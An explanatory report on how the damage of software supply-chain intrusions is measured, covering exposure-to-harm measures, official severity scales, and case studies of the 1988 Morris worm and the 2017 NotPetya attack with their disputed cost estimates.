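# Assessing the consequences of major intrusions into AI platforms and software supply chains

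## How the consequences of a supply-chain intrusion are measured

A software supply chain is everything used to make a program and deliver it to users, including other people's code, the tools that assemble the program, the public stores that distribute it, and later updates. In a supply-chain intrusion, an intruder breaks into one of these points and uses it to reach the many organisations that already trust it. It is hard to establish how much damage such an intrusion does, and the question became pressing in July 2026, after an intrusion into Hugging Face, the best-known public site for sharing AI models.

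Most of the code in a modern program was written by people outside the team that builds it. A team building a booking website writes the code specific to bookings. The rest, such as code that formats dates or connects to a database, comes from a package registry, which is a public store of software components. Programmers who work in the language JavaScript use the registry npm, and those who work in Python use PyPI. The team lists the components it wants, and an installation tool automatically downloads them, along with any components they require, and any that those require in turn. Every component installed this way is a dependency of the website, and one brought in by another component is an indirect dependency. A list of twenty components can easily bring in several hundred, most of them unfamiliar to the team.

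A model hub does the same job for AI. It hosts trained models and the datasets people use to train and test them. A trained model consists of large files of numbers, usually with some code and settings. A program can fetch a model by name, just as it fetches a component.

Much of this fetching happens without anyone watching. When a programmer changes something, an automated build pipeline collects the dependencies, tests the result, assembles the finished program and publishes it, perhaps dozens of times a day. To do this it needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. Pipeline credentials tend to give broad access, which may include the company's cloud servers, its customer database and its publishing account on the registry.

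Suppose an intruder steals the password of the only person who maintains a small date-formatting component and publishes a new version containing malicious code. Many dependency lists accept any recent version, so the next installation picks up the malicious one without anyone choosing it. The code then runs on laptops and in pipelines where credentials are stored. If one of those credentials allows publishing another component, the intruder can add malicious code to that one too. A worm is malicious software that repeats this step from victim to victim without further human action.

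The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a research database, recorded 211 operations against EU member states in 2024 and 179 in 2025, but the number of targets rose from 357 to 388, or from about 1.7 to 2.2 per operation. In *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger interpret this as support for the idea that single incidents increasingly hit several organisations at once, and link it to a rise in attacks on supply chains and digital providers. The evidence is weak because it covers only one year's change and only recorded cases.

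### The ladder from exposure to harm

The numbers reported after an intrusion are of six different kinds, which can be ordered from measures of what could have happened to measures of what actually happened.

| Measure | Evidence needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent projects | Published dependency lists | Anyone who cares to look; registries and code-hosting sites keep totals |
| Downloads | Server logs for the hours when the malicious version was available | The registry or model hub |
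| Executions | Records on the receiving machine showing that the code ran | Each victim, and security companies whose monitoring software sits on the machine |
| Credentials taken | Records of outgoing traffic, or a copy of the intruder's haul | The intruder; victims and investigators in part |
| Credentials used | Access logs of whatever service the credential opens | Cloud providers, registries and the account owners |
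| Realised harm | Company accounts, insurance claims, lost output, hospital records | Victims and the specialists they hire |

Accurate headlines about the same intrusion could give very different figures. Suppose, for example, that 50,000 public projects depend on the date-formatting component. The malicious version stays available for three hours, during which the registry logs 30,000 downloads. The code runs on 4,000 machines and takes 9,000 credentials. The intruder tries 60 of them, and two companies lose money.

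The figures can rise from one step to the next. In this example, there are more stolen credentials than executions because one machine can hold several keys. Each step also uses a different unit: projects, file transfers, machines, keys, and finally money or injury. No fixed rate converts one unit into another, and a rate calculated for one intrusion will not apply to the next, since the malicious version may have been available for ten minutes in one case and ten days in another. Comparing the number of downloads in one intrusion with the number of stolen credentials in another therefore cannot show which attack was worse, even if both counts are accurate.

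Each measure is also inaccurate in its own way. A count of dependent projects includes abandoned ones and those that require an older, clean version, but it omits companies' private code. Download counts can overstate or understate the number of machines reached, since one pipeline may fetch the same file fifty times, while a company may fetch it once and copy it to a thousand machines. Security companies can observe executions only on their customers' machines, so any wider total is an extrapolation.

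Victims often cannot tell which credentials an intruder took, so they have to assume the loss of every credential the malicious code could have read. Others then repeat that assumed figure as a count of thefts. It is even harder to establish whether anyone later used a stolen key, because using a valid key leaves much the same record as ordinary work, and many organisations delete their access logs after some weeks or months. "No evidence of misuse" can therefore mean either that investigators searched complete logs and found nothing or that there were no logs to search.

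Cost evidence is scarce because victims and the firms that help them recover have the best data but little incentive to pool or publish it (Leiserson 2025, *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*). Some figures do come out, for instance in filings to regulators, but companies differ over which losses they attribute to the incident. Leiserson calls independent assessments of cost almost non-existent.

Three terms distinguish the main levels of measurement. *Exposure* means having been in a position to receive or run the malicious item, even if that never happened. Counts of dependent projects and most download figures measure exposure. *Confirmed compromise* requires evidence that the intruder gained access to a particular victim's system or data. *Realised harm* is the resulting loss: money, stolen data, halted work, damaged systems or injury. The more useful figures tend to arrive later. Anyone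 can look up dependent projects within minutes of the news, but realised harm may take years to emerge, when few people are still tracking it.

### Secrets read, content altered, service stopped

Two intrusions that reach the same height on the ladder can still do quite different damage. A 2014 US statute defines an incident as something that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system, or puts them in imminent jeopardy. The three kinds of harm correspond to somebody reading secrets, altering content or stopping a service. The clause about imminent jeopardy also covers near misses, in which somebody stops an intrusion before it does the harm it made possible. Federal bodies report incidents to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, on a form that uses this definition.

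A single break-in can stop a service, alter content and expose secrets, but the remedies have little in common. A company whose service has stopped knows at once and can usually restore it from copies, though it will not get back the weeks of lost work. Altered content can be reversed only if somebody notices the change and has a clean original for comparison. Until then, every copy that users download spreads the alteration further. The exposure of a secret cannot be undone. The owner of a stolen key can make it useless to the thief by cancelling it and issuing another, but there is no equivalent remedy for a stolen medical record.

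Reversibility therefore needs to be scored separately from the number of victims, and some official scoring does this. US incident handlers score an event on eight attributes, including its effect on the organisation's functions, its effect on information, and its recoverability, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023). The lowest grade of recoverability means that recovery is impossible, and the guidelines give the example of sensitive data that an intruder has taken and posted publicly. A month-long factory shutdown ranks as more recoverable than that, even if it loses far more money.

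Delay also complicates measurement. Stopped services cause harm immediately, but an intruder may keep a stolen credential for months before using it, or sell it to someone who does, and by then it may be impossible to trace the harm to the original break-in. A hidden change in a widely used component may do nothing until its author chooses. An early estimate therefore captures most of the harm from a stoppage and perhaps very little of the harm from theft or tampering. This bias always makes quiet intrusions look less harmful than they are.

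### Official scales

Governments use severity scales mainly to decide who should respond to an incident and how fast. AMU Edge's *White House releases new Cyber Incident Severity Schema* summarises the six levels of the 2016 US schema, which run from 0 for an inconsequential event to 5 for an imminent threat. In CISA's fuller wording, a "High" incident is "likely to result in a demonstrable impact" on public safety, national security, the economy or public confidence, among other things. A "Severe" incident is likely to have a significant impact, and an "Emergency" poses an imminent threat to large-scale critical services, the stability of the government or American lives.

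All of this wording concerns future consequences, so an incident can be rated Severe on the day it is discovered and turn out to have done almost no harm, without anyone having made an error. The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, describes the rating as a weighted average. Each attribute has a weight, each answer has a score, and the weighted scores combine into a number between 0 and 100, which corresponds to a colour from white to black. Because the scores are averaged, mild answers can offset an extreme one. Permanent data loss, for example, may raise the total only modestly if every service kept running.

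Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) numbers its categories in the opposite order. In its *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023), category 1 is a national emergency and category 6 is an attack on an individual. The category determines whether ministers, the NCSC or a local police force takes charge. Here too, one category can cover both harm and the risk of harm. Category 3 includes an attack with a serious impact on a large organisation and one that only "poses a considerable risk" to central government or essential services.

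The scale that comes closest to measuring realised harm is run by the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent British non-profit. The insurance industry set it up largely so that insurers and their customers could agree in advance on which catastrophes a policy covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* describes the method. Analysts estimate how many organisations lost £1,000 or more in their UK operations, and the total loss to all of them. These two figures determine a category from 0 to 5. IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) gives the thresholds for Category 5 as more than £5 billion in losses and more than 136,000 affected organisations, roughly one British business in forty.

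Jaguar Land Rover is the centre's best-known case. An attack in August 2025 forced the carmaker to shut down its computer systems, which stopped production for several weeks. The CMC put the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations, and rated the event category 3. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, most of that was lost manufacturing output at the company and its suppliers. The damage spread through businesses that sell car parts and cars, not through a compromised software component. The case is still a worked example of costing, and the CMC was fairly candid about its estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* reports a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion around the central figure. According to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre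 plans expansion in US*, four to six people worked on the estimate full time for over a month. They relied on public data and conversations with suppliers, because Jaguar Land Rover itself could not comment.

Even the most careful public estimate of a British cyber attack is made without access to the victim's accounts. The CMC counts interrupted business, repairs, the cost of responding, extortion payments, stolen funds and knock-on losses. It deliberately leaves out fines, legal liability, compensation and harm to individuals, partly because nobody knows those sums in the first weeks and partly because many only move money from one party to another. Ilia Kolochenko of the security company ImmuniWeb told Infosecurity Magazine that the £1.9 billion might be a small fraction of the true loss, since rivals abroad could go on exploiting any stolen trade secrets for years. He offered no evidence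 of such a theft, but his point about the method holds, because an estimate of immediate losses would leave out the later losses from one.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* reports the centre's trial ratings, which show the effect of these choices. In May 2023, criminals stole data through MOVEit, a program that organisations use to send large files. The theft affected more than 2,000 organisations and some 64 million people worldwide, but the CMC judged the economic impact on the UK "close to negligible". A year later, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The CMC rated this event category 3, although no attacker was involved.

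Of the two, MOVEit looks far more like the intrusions into registries and model hubs, because the attackers exploited one piece of shared software to steal secrets from thousands of victims and left most services running. Such an event will nearly always score low on a scale that counts financial losses in one country during the first month. That score is reasonable for an insurer's purposes, but it would be a poor guide to what the thieves can still do with the data.

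No official body appears to have published a severity rating for any software supply-chain intrusion of 2026. The CMC rated two events in its first year, the attack on Jaguar Land Rover and the pair of attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, and its American counterpart is not due to open until 2027. Governments mostly publish totals. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the NCSC had handled over 200 "nationally significant" incidents in a year, 18 of them "highly significant". NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026) reported three "highly significant" incidents in the first three months of 2026, the country's first since 2021/22, but did not name them. Anyone ranking the year's supply-chain intrusions therefore has to work from the ladder.

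Reports on individual cases sometimes cite a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, not the consequences of an intrusion. The base score, which is the one usually quoted, combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw (over the internet or only at the keyboard, with or without a password, with or without a user's mistake) and how badly a successful attack would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability on the affected system. It does not depend on how many people run the software or whether anyone has attacked it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software behind a large share of the world's secure websites, received 5.0 under the version then in use, the same as many little-known bugs. Optional parts of the system let an organisation adjust the score for actual attacks and its own circumstances,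 but figures in news reports rarely include these adjustments. In many supply-chain intrusions, the software that delivers the damage has no flaw to score, as when an attacker uses a stolen password to publish a malicious version and the registry distributes it like any other release.

### Cost and importance

Ciaran Martin, who chairs the CMC's technical committee and earlier founded the NCSC, has acknowledged that its scale leaves out harm to people. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a laboratory that processes blood tests for London hospitals, delayed operations and ran down blood stocks. The CMC put the attack in category 2, with a cost between £100 million and £1 billion. Infosecurity Magazine reports that at the centre's launch Martin called it a mid-level event by that measure, but said he would still describe it in a speech the next day as one of the most impactful recent attacks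 on Britain because of its effect on people.

He also gave Computer Weekly an example from Ireland, where a ransomware attack in 2021 halted much of the national health service, including cancer surgery. He said the service had no duty to notify regulators until the criminals began publishing patients' data. Because of rules like this, later writers can draw on legal notices with figures for stolen data but may have no such record of cancelled operations.

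"Most consequential" can therefore mean at least two things. One is the greatest direct damage, in financial losses or harm to people, and by that standard the Jaguar Land Rover attack ranks first on the British list. The other is the greatest historical importance, which depends on *lasting effects* that remain after the clean-up, such as stolen secrets still in use, new laws, new institutions and new habits among programmers. Attacks often rank differently on these two measures. An attack that causes large losses may leave everyone working as before, while one that does little damage, or is caught in time, may change how a whole industry checks its code.

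An intrusion's importance is harder to establish than its cost. Estimating the cost requires data that someone already has, but claiming that the intrusion led to a law or an institution requires judging what would have happened without it, and reforms that follow an attack have often been drafted years earlier. Both are hard to establish for the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in November 1988. Estimates of its cost were only guesses, and its reputation rests almost entirely on what people built afterwards.

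## The Morris worm of 1988: a guessed count and lasting institutions

In 1988 the internet was a research network of about 60,000 computers at universities, government laboratories and companies. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell, released a program onto the network from a machine at MIT to hide that the program came from Cornell. By the next morning copies were running at Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton, Purdue, NASA and several military sites.

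The program was a worm, though many people at the time called it a virus. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in two widely used programs, guessing passwords, and using lists of trusted machines, which let someone logged in on one computer use another without a password. It could run only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines with the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so most of the network was never in danger.

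The Morris worm is a useful first case because it spread under conditions similar to those of a supply-chain intrusion. Thousands of machines ran the same software, and many relied on other machines to authenticate users. The worm was not itself a supply-chain intrusion, since nobody had tampered with a component or an update.

### An overload nobody intended

According to the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to show how weak security on the network was. He meant the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed. To keep copies from piling up on a machine, he had each arriving copy check whether the machine already had one. An administrator could have stopped the worm by faking a "yes", so Morris had it install itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often copies would return to the same machine.

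The hour-by-hour chronology in *The Internet Worm Incident*, by the Purdue computer scientist Spafford (1991), shows how much Morris underestimated the number of times the worm would try to infect the same machine. One machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts from Cornell computers between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about thirty copies running there.

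The check was faulty as well. Eichin and Rochlis, who took the program apart with colleagues at MIT, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that copies arriving within seconds of each other could miss one another and then run indefinitely. The check could also time out on a slow machine, so the more overloaded a computer became, the more likely it was to keep new copies. Even a copy that lost the check went on guessing passwords for a while before it quit. A machine running many copies also attacked its neighbours faster.

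The load average, the usual measure of this kind of strain, is roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. A gateway machine's load average was normally below 10 in the evening. At the University of Utah it reached 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

The worm did not destroy data or try to, left nothing behind to activate later, and almost never gained administrator privileges. Eichin and Rochlis attribute its "failure" to the reinfection fault, because the resulting overload made people notice it. This complicates any judgement of the harm, since a version that worked as Morris intended would have caused less disruption that week but could have stayed on many more machines for much longer. Computer experts cited in *Computer Security* (1989), a US General Accounting Office review for Congress, thought that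 a slightly altered worm could have erased files, or quietly changed them for weeks.

Some of the disruption came from efforts to stop the worm. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half of them were infected. Officials closed the mail links between the military and civilian parts of the network for almost a day. Many sites turned off email, which was also how fixes were distributed. Morris, alarmed by how fast the worm was spreading, had phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions at 3:34 a.m. for stopping it. The message was stuck at a disabled mail relay for about twenty hours and did almost no good.

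Most sites were clear of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release, but some were still disconnected more than three weeks later. Other sites had much shorter outages than popular accounts suggest. Metzger (1998) recalled in *10th anniversary of the Internet Worm* that the research company Bellcore shut down most of its network on the morning of the attack and had most of it back that evening.

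### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

At about ten on the Thursday night, a Boston television crew arrived at MIT. James Bruce, the vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network, told the crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. Three months later, Eichin and Rochlis called the infection rate "a pure guess", though one that had seemed reasonable at the time. The 60,000 figure was better founded because it came from a presentation at an engineering meeting that October. Reporters applied the 10 per cent to all 60,000 computers and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

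The calculation rests on two weak assumptions. Nobody had counted the 200 or so infected machines that the guess implied at MIT, and nobody had reason to think MIT was typical. GAO objected in 1989 to treating MIT as typical, because sites differed in their share of vulnerable machines. The University of Pennsylvania's logs showed 210 infection attempts in twelve hours, but none of its machines was susceptible. A staff member at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines, and gave a figure of about 2,500.

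Better-informed guesses were lower. GAO cites a Harvard researcher who had asked users over the network and estimated that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford puts the figure at less than 5 per cent of machines, which means fewer than 3,000, but does not show how he reached it. In *A Tour of the Worm*, one of the earliest technical analyses, Seeley says only that the total was in the hundreds or thousands. If the Stanford message is literally true, that campus alone had more than 1,250 infected machines, which would rule out the bottom of the Harvard range, but the message was written hurriedly during the crisis. A total in the low thousands fits the evidence best, and 6,000 is possible but probably too high.

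No official count exists to settle it. GAO's explanation is that no organisation had the job of collecting one.

Writers repeated the guess for decades. GAO's summary says the worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers, although a later chapter explains how weak the basis for that number was. Zalud's trade article *Viruses* (1989) gives 6,200, which looks like a count but has no visible basis. The FBI's thirtieth-anniversary account, *The Morris Worm*, gives an estimated 6,000 out of 60,000. Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out* cites those same two figures to support its claim that the worm paralysed a tenth of the internet. This is circular, because the 6,000 was derived from the estimate of a tenth. The claim also treats infected machines as paralysed ones, but some infected computers kept working, and some healthy ones went offline because their owners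 unplugged them.

### Costs from $100,000 to $96 million

The cost estimates are further apart than the counts, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to more than $53,000 | Dealing with the worm at one installation | Second Circuit |
| $72,500 | NASA's Ames Research Center | GAO |
| $100,000 | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | GAO |
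| $100,000 to $10 million | All sites, by the Harvard researcher's estimate | GAO |
| $96 million | Disruption across all sites | Zalud |

If the laboratories' own figures are right, the lowest total must be too low, because Ames and Livermore alone add up to $172,500. The highest total, $96 million, is also hard to believe. It works out at about $15,500 for each of Zalud's 6,200 computers, yet most sites removed the program in two days and it damaged no files.

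Dividing the Harvard researcher's upper figures in the same way gives about $3,300 a machine. The number of machines accounts for a factor of about two in the nearly tenfold gap between $10 million and $96 million, and the cost assigned to each machine accounts for a factor of almost five, so most of the disagreement would have remained even with a perfect count.

Estimates of the cost per machine vary because they depend on what is counted as a cost. The losses at Ames and Livermore were mainly staff time. A salaried administrator who spends two days removing a worm costs the employer no extra cash, but other work goes undone, so an accountant may reasonably enter either zero or two days' pay. Livermore also made all its users change their passwords, which was a consequence of the worm but also overdue maintenance. At MIT, almost everyone who took the program apart belonged to a volunteer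 student computing group, so a tally based on payroll would miss their nights of work. Anyone estimating the total must also decide what an idle research computer is worth per hour, and whether to count three weeks offline when the site chose to stay disconnected.

The court's range is also hard to interpret because an "installation" could be a department with a handful of workstations or a campus with thousands. Berkeley alone had over 2,000 computers on the network. The trial did not have to produce a total, because the statute required losses of at least $1,000 across all victims within a year, and a single badly hit site could exceed that many times over. The range is good evidence that the worm did real and uneven damage, but multiplying it by a number of sites would only produce another guess.

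### What the worm started and what had already begun

The worm's clearest lasting effect was the creation of a central contact point for such attacks. On the night of the attack, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and those who worked out a repair had no reliable way to distribute it. Someone at NASA pointed Eichin and Rochlis's group at MIT to the team at Berkeley, and the two groups could work together because neither university had disconnected from the network. A Berkeley researcher worked out one of the worm's main routes of entry at about eight on Thursday morning, but colleagues did not read his message for more than twelve hours.

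On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, held a review meeting in Baltimore, where participants recommended a permanent crisis centre. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created the internet's first network, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), later renamed the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT began with a five-person office and more than a hundred specialists on call. It could make recommendations but not give orders. DARPA meant it as a model for other groups, and in February 1989 the Department of Energy began building its own centre at Livermore.

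The sources disagree about what immediately prompted CERT's creation. GAO dates CERT to mid-November. Spafford writes that DARPA acted after a separate break-in on a military computer on 29 November, because it came so soon after the worm. Perhaps planning had started by the middle of the month and the second incident sped it up, though neither source states this. In both accounts, the worm had exposed the gap and experts had asked for someone to fill it before DARPA did. This is about as strong as evidence of causation gets in this field, even if the second break-in may also have been necessary.

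The worm's legal effect is easier to overstate. Morris was convicted under a provision that Congress had added to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, two years before he released the worm. According to the Second Circuit, a jury found him guilty, and in 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine, and the cost of his supervision. Histories usually call this the first felony conviction under the Act. GAO's review supports the narrower claim that federal prosecutors had not yet brought any case over a virus or worm by the spring of 1989, when it was unclear whether the Act covered one.

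The appeal judges interpreted the law as requiring proof that Morris intended to get into the computers, but not that he intended to cause a loss, as he had argued. An earlier version of the provision had repeated the requirement of a guilty state of mind before the part about damage, and Congress had dropped the repetition in 1986. The judges also rejected his argument that he had merely exceeded his access because he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. He had used the mail program to get into other people's machines, not to send mail, and the worm went to computers where he had no account. The ruling on intent mattered most because Morris had misjudged a reinfection rate. If the law had required intent to damage, it might not have covered an experiment that overloaded computers by mistake.

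The third effect usually credited to the worm is a change in how people viewed trust between machines, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the three. Eichin and Rochlis explain the flaw well. The trusted-machine lists granted access based on the computer, not the person using it, so an account stayed open even when its owner was away. But experts already knew this. A 1987 article had discussed break-ins that used the same feature, and several people had warned Berkeley about the mail program setting that the worm exploited. MIT had already built Kerberos, a system in which a central server confirms each user's identity and issues temporary passes, and its designers had presented it at a conference nine months before the attack.

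The worm drew attention to these warnings, but habits changed slowly. GAO found in 1989 that some sites discouraged the trusted lists while others kept them for convenience, and many systems still offered the feature fifteen years later. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had reportedly not supplied fixes for the flaws it used. The intruders of November and December 1988 got in through a different flaw, for which Berkeley had sent out a fix in October. The research organisation Mitre had installed the fix on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders found. In July 1989 GAO's Jack Brock told a House subcommittee that security had improved since the attack, though the Los Angeles Times headlined its report of his testimony *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*.

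The analysts also drew opposite lessons about running the same software everywhere. Eichin and Rochlis thought the worm showed the value of variety, since machines with other hardware or operating systems had been safe. Spafford warned against promoting incompatible software as a defence. Shared systems had let the worm spread, but they had also let programmers across the country study one program and share repairs that worked on each other's machines. Both points are correct, and nothing done after the worm settled which matters more.

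Political interest in the network's security also began before the worm. The congressional request that led to GAO's review is dated 14 October 1988, nearly three weeks before the attack, and GAO later agreed with the chairman's office to make the worm the review's subject. Officials were already planning a larger national research network. The general public, though, seems to have first learned of the internet through the worm. Gellman's *The Computer Heard ‘Round the Nation* (1988) described the internet on the front page of the Washington Post that November, and he later recalled that the episode introduced it to many readers and journalists.

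The worm infected only a few thousand computers, compared with hundreds of thousands for worms of the early 2000s, but these were perhaps one in twenty of all machines on the network in 1988. They included computers at most of the country's major research centres, and users saw them slow to a halt. Many of these users ran the network or advised the agencies that paid for it, and within six days they were meeting with officials from DARPA, the FBI and the CIA. The same overload a few years later might have cost more, but a CERT would already have existed to take reports.

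## NotPetya, 2017: destruction through a software update

NotPetya, a worm that broke out in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, made computers unusable on purpose, whereas the Morris worm of 1988 overloaded them by mistake and left their files alone. NotPetya was also a true supply-chain intrusion, unlike the Morris worm, because it started from an ordinary software update. It is still the standard example of how expensive such an intrusion can be. The usual estimate of its cost is $10 billion, but the losses that victims have reported come to far less.

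### From a tax program to ports and hospitals

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that sends tax information to the government. Most companies doing business in Ukraine used it, including the local offices of foreign ones. The program regularly checked for updates on a server at its maker, a small family firm in Kyiv.

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) charges six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks. It alleges that the GRU group gained access to M.E.Doc's code and added a backdoor to updates in April, May and June 2017. The altered software also sent back each customer's company registration number, so the intruders could identify whose computers they could reach. On 27 June, for a little over three hours, they redirected update requests from customers' computers to a server in France, which sent back NotPetya.

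After that the worm spread on its own. It collected passwords from each infected machine and used them to log in to others. It also exploited flaws in Windows, and one of its attack tools had been developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked that April. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but a company that had installed it on most of its machines was still at risk. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that the worm could take passwords from a computer without the fix and use them to enter computers that had it. The worm then encrypted the files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Paying was useless because the attackers could not decrypt the files.

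Multinationals were vulnerable because many ran a single internal network, on which an administrator's password might work in dozens of countries. Andy Greenberg, a journalist who wrote a book about the GRU group, told the podcast host Jack Rhysider that the shipping company Maersk had just one computer with M.E.Doc that he knew of, in its Odessa office. The worm spread from that computer, disabling about 49,000 Maersk computers and stopping work at 17 port terminals. It entered the drug maker Merck through a server in Ukraine. It infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds and over 40,000 in all, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023). The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, and Crosignani and colleagues note that it had never fully integrated its systems.

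The worm also reached Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, through a network connection to another victim. The main cardiology, radiology and surgery systems were down for about a week, and staff had to repeat laboratory tests before operations. The New Jersey judges noted that there was no evidence of injury or death from NotPetya anywhere.

Maersk recovered partly by luck. The servers that held its user accounts and permissions were each other's only backups, and the worm wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Its shipping volume fell by only about 20 per cent during that time, because staff handled the rest by hand.

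Ukraine suffered the most damage. The security company ESET estimated its share at 80 per cent, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Greenberg counted 22 banks, six power companies, two airports, four Kyiv hospitals and nearly every government agency among the victims. Cash machines and card payments failed across the country.

### The ten-billion-dollar figure

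In February 2018 the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", as quoted in Defense Daily's *White House Blames Russian Military For NotPetya Global Cyber Attack*. An article by Greenberg in Wired made the $10 billion damage estimate widely known that August. He attributed it to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to him. The White House does not appear to have published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether the total includes losses in Ukraine or losses to the victims' customers.

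Crosignani and colleagues searched regulatory filings and some 4,500 news articles for losses reported by publicly traded companies, and found figures for eight.

| Company | Reported loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and clean-up in 2017 |
| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue at its European subsidiary TNT Express, and repairs |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and other exceptional costs |
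| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs; the rest lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Halted production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million in repairs |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Apparently mostly sales that slipped by a quarter |
| WPP | $15 million | Costs before insurance |

These figures add up to $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the White House figure. The sum is rough because it mixes lost revenue with spending, and a company that cannot ship a product also saves some of the cost of making it. For Maersk, the table uses $300 million, the top of the $250 million to $300 million range that FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* quotes from the company's annual report.

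Estimates of Merck's losses from the attack depend heavily on the period counted. Merck reported $260 million of lost sales in 2017 and another $150 million in 2018. Partly because the attack had stopped production, the company also borrowed doses of its Gardasil 9 vaccine from a US government stockpile, which reduced sales in the third quarter of 2017 by about $240 million. It returned some of the doses by the end of the year, so the reduction for 2017 was about $125 million, and it regained that amount in sales in 2018. The company's total sales in 2017 were $40.1 billion, according to Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*.

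In its insurance dispute, Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, twice the figure in the table, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. A company has reason to include everything its policy might cover in an insurance claim, but to report to shareholders only the costs it can identify that year. A later estimate for FedEx was also higher. Property Claim Services (PCS), which estimates insurers' losses from disasters, put it at about $1 billion in Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?* (2019). Using the higher figures for Merck and FedEx raises the total for the eight companies to about $3.1 billion.

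Roughly $7 billion would then have to come from Ukraine, private companies and listed victims outside the table, such as the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain. This is possible, since the total would be about $9 billion if ESET's 80 per cent applied to money and the eight companies' original $1.8 billion were the other 20 per cent. But an antivirus company can see infections much more easily than losses, and a ruined computer in a small Kyiv firm probably cost less than one in a Merck factory. The $10 billion may be right, but the known company figures account for only about a third of it.

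The claim that NotPetya was the costliest attack ever is no better supported. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) describes Johansmeyer's database of large cyber losses since 1998, for which he had to choose among published estimates. In an earlier article, he put NotPetya at $11.9 billion in 2023 prices, far below the $66.6 billion he gave for MyDoom, a 2004 email worm. But the MyDoom figure is PCS's $38 billion raised by 3 per cent a year, and he acknowledges that almost none of the public estimates come with a method. Many repeat one another, as the estimates for the Morris worm did.

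He also wrote that the stock market did not react. That may be true of the market as a whole, but Crosignani and colleagues found that the eight companies' shares fell by about 5 per cent on average when they disclosed the damage.

### Losses passed on to customers

Maersk's $300 million loss does not include losses at other companies, such as a factory that ran out of parts because they were in a Maersk container. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure such losses. They identified 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies from a commercial database of trading relationships, and took yearly accounts for 2014 to 2018 from another database covering nearly 16,000 firms.

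They compared how profits changed after the attack at these customers and at similar firms with no link to a victim. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, but one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, which the worm did not infect. If their profits had moved together until 2017 and only the Maersk customer's then fell, the attack is the likely cause. The method works well here because a customer's own security did not affect whether its shipping company had an office in Ukraine.

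Customers' yearly profits, as a share of their assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. This is a large drop, since the median firm earned about 5 per cent of its assets. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 2.5 points. The damage was concentrated among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the victim's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. There was no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

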